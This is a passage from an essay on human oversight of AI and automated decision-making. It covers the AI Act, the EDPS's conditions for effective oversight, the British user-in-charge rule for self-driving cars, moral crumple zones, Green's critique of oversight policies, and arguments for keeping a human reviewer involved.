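Article 14 will not apply directly to some of the operations in which researchers have measured human limits most carefully. Cars and aircraft have their own safety legislation, and the 2026 amendment treats machinery similarly. The Commission must write machinery requirements that reflect those in the AI Act and apply by August 2028. It must also take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules. These sectors could therefore end up with vaguer rules than Article 14, or with more precise ones, as Level 3 cars already have under Regulation 157.

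### The data protection supervisor's conditions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed the overseer's working conditions more directly in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The TechDispatch adopts four necessary conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues, which are similar to the four that Langer and colleagues list. Three of the conditions it adopts have a rough equivalent in the AI Act.

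| EDPS condition | Closest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The system gives the operator a way to intervene | Article 14, on overriding and stopping the system |
| The operator has the information needed to judge its decisions | Articles 13 and 14, on instructions and interpretation |
| The operator has the agency to override it when appropriate | Article 26, on authority |
| The operator's intentions fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair | No direct equivalent |

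The EDPS treats time separately from the four conditions, as something the organisation should provide, and observes that organisations usually automate decisions to make them faster. Time arguably belongs among the conditions, since the others are of little use without it.

Organisations can also discourage overseers from using their authority. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. More training would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued. According to the European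 Union's data protection supervisor, many staff processed the notices without a proper review.

The EDPS paper is useful because it shows what regulators could ask for under the existing words "effectively" and "support". It does not offer a legal interpretation, so a company can ignore its advice about time without breaking any rule.

### The British rule for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. The *user-in-charge* is someone in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. While the self-driving feature is on, this person cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance and seat belts. The company behind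 the self-driving feature must answer to the regulator for how the car drives.

If the car needs the person to take over, it issues a transition demand, as Level 3 cars do under Regulation 157. The law then works as follows:

1. The demand starts a *transition period*, during which the car continues to drive itself and the immunity continues.
2. If the person takes control during this period, they become the driver, with a driver's ordinary responsibilities.
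3. If they have not taken control when the period ends, the immunity ends anyway.
4. The car still has to deal safely with the lack of a response, for example by stopping.

The third step is fair only if the transition period is long enough. The Act makes this a condition of authorisation, so that the user-in-charge has time to prepare and take control. It also requires that the person be able to perceive the demand. Unlike Article 14, the British law explicitly connects the human task with the time people need for it. It does not set a number of seconds, which may be wise because the time needed depends on the car and the road.

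But a period that is long enough for most people will still be too short for some. In the earlier invented example of drivers who were reading, 153 in 1,000 had not responded after ten seconds. With a ten-second transition period, all 153 would lose their immunity, including any who were trying to take over. Prosecutors would still have to prove an offence, but some traffic offences, such as speeding, don't require proof that the driver was careless. The regulator should look at the slowest responses when it decides whether a period is long enough, or the law will expose people to prosecution for being slower than average.

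The British government said in 2025 that it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Until courts decide real cases, it will be hard to know how they will treat a person who responded a few seconds late.

### Who deserves the blame

The British immunity reflects a moral principle that applies to other kinds of oversight too. The argument goes like this:

1. A person deserves blame for failing to do something only if they had a fair chance to do it.
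2. Some oversight jobs ask for more than anyone in that position can do.
3. The overseers in these jobs therefore don't deserve blame when they fail for that reason.
4. The organisation that designed or assigned the job could have found this out and changed it.
5. The organisation therefore bears at least part of the responsibility for the harm.

The first premise is the principle that "ought implies can". Few people would deny that it applies to a reviewer who gets one minute to read a ten-minute log. It is harder to apply when the task is possible but nobody can do it every time. Suppose an excellent reviewer catches 98% of 500 faulty cases a year and misses ten. The reviewer could probably have caught any one of the ten, and in hindsight each may look obvious. But an employer who punishes every miss demands a perfect record, which nobody can achieve over 500 cases. A fairer test is whether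 the reviewer took reasonable care given the time and information they had.

The argument also does not excuse overseers who make themselves unable to oversee. The vigilance decrement does not excuse the Uber operator in Tempe for choosing to stream a television show. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. She was the only party punished criminally, since prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although the company had removed the second person from the car and switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

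Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this kind of role a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with limited control over an accident can absorb the blame for it and protect the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish developed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. These cases show how the public and the press can focus on the nearest person, but a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. The term also doesn't imply that anyone planned it, since a company may add a reviewer in good faith and realize only after an accident that it can conveniently blame them.

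Assigning blame in this way can leave the risk unchanged or make it worse. Suppose an overloaded review team misses errors that cause £500,000 of harm a year, and more reviewers would prevent nearly all of it for £200,000. A company that has to pay for the harm will hire them. If it can instead dismiss one reviewer after each scandal and leave the victims with their losses, it has no financial reason to change anything. The EDPS therefore advises organisations to investigate why a controller had so many alerts, not just why the controller missed one.

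A law may make a company pay for harm even if nobody there did anything wrong, because the company is better able than the victim to prevent the harm or insure against it. This supports putting the legal duty on providers and deployers even when moral blame is hard to settle.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can cause harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and identified two flaws. First, research suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make governments more comfortable using faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person appears to be in control.

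Green would reverse the burden of proof. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopted the system. In the recruitment example, the employer would have to show, before rejecting anyone, that recruiters catch wrongful rejections in 84 seconds. Public review suits government agencies better than private employers, but a regulator could examine an employer's evidence in confidence.

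The first flaw he describes is too broad if it means that people cannot oversee any algorithm. Much of his evidence concerns people who make decisions with an algorithm's advice, such as judges who see a risk score, and it may not apply to someone who checks a few clear-cut cases with plenty of time. His proposal still holds, because an agency whose oversight works should be able to show it. The second flaw is harder to measure, since it depends on what governments would have done without the policies. Robodebt is at least a warning, because the scheme caused widespread injustice even though staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices.

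### Four replies in defence of human oversight

Critics of strict requirements have four good reasons to keep a person involved. Only the first and third could also help justify counting that person as a safeguard, and only if someone has measured how well the person performs.

Imperfect review often still catches some errors, and a reviewer who catches 40% of them may be well worth the salary, but a safety case can take credit only for that 40%, not for 99%. Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose an AI system gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If the reviewer corrects 80 of those but mistakenly reverses 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 errors, 218 decisions are now wrong, more than without the reviewer. The review may still be worthwhile if the 80 corrected errors were much more serious than the 98 new ones, but the company needs to know how many errors its reviewers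 correct and how many they introduce.

Review may also fail to correct the errors that lawmakers care about most, such as discrimination, even when reviewers catch many typing mistakes. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair advice more than the biased advice.

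Surgeons and firefighters knowingly take on work in which even the best of them sometimes fail. Their consent can make it fair to ask them to try, provided they know the odds and can refuse. But it doesn't make them more likely to succeed, and the people who depend on them may not have agreed to the same odds. These professionals also have training, colleagues and rest periods to support them. An employee who has to approve hundreds of AI decisions a day, and who may be tired of the requests by noon, often has none of these. Their example supports asking skilled people to do difficult work, but it gives no reason to assume they will do it reliably.

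Strict limits can delay systems that are safer overall, and people can die as a result. This is the most serious objection to demanding proof that human supervision works. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, and automated cars with often inattentive supervisors have 60. Keeping the automated cars off the road until their supervisors become reliable would mean 40 more of these crashes. A regulator should probably allow the cars, even though the supervisors perform badly.

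The figure of 60 has to come from the system as people actually use it. If it is a prediction that assumes supervisors will rescue 90% of 600 dangerous failures, the comparison may be badly wrong. If they rescue only 50%, there will be 300 crashes, three times as many as with human drivers. Good results on the road can justify approving the whole system, including its supervisors as they actually behave, but don't show that the supervisors could cope with less reliable software or twice as many cars.

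An organisation can be accountable for automated decisions without having a person review every one. The AI Act puts duties on providers and deployers, and the British Act makes a company answer for how a self-driving car behaves. Removing the reviewer may still remove accountability, because people who lose a job or a benefit want someone to answer for the decision, and the company might say that the computer decided. To guard against this, the organisation can give a named manager the authority to suspend the system and have appeals heard by someone with time to read the whole file.

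Gaube and colleagues describe a similar division of labour. Some overseers check individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns over days or weeks and can change the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. In the recruitment example, the employer could ask one of its two recruiters to spend four minutes on each rejection in a random sample and the other to handle appeals. The employer would then learn how often the software is wrong, and rejected applicants would have someone with the time and authority to correct a mistake. Some wrongful rejections would still reach applicants before anyone caught them.
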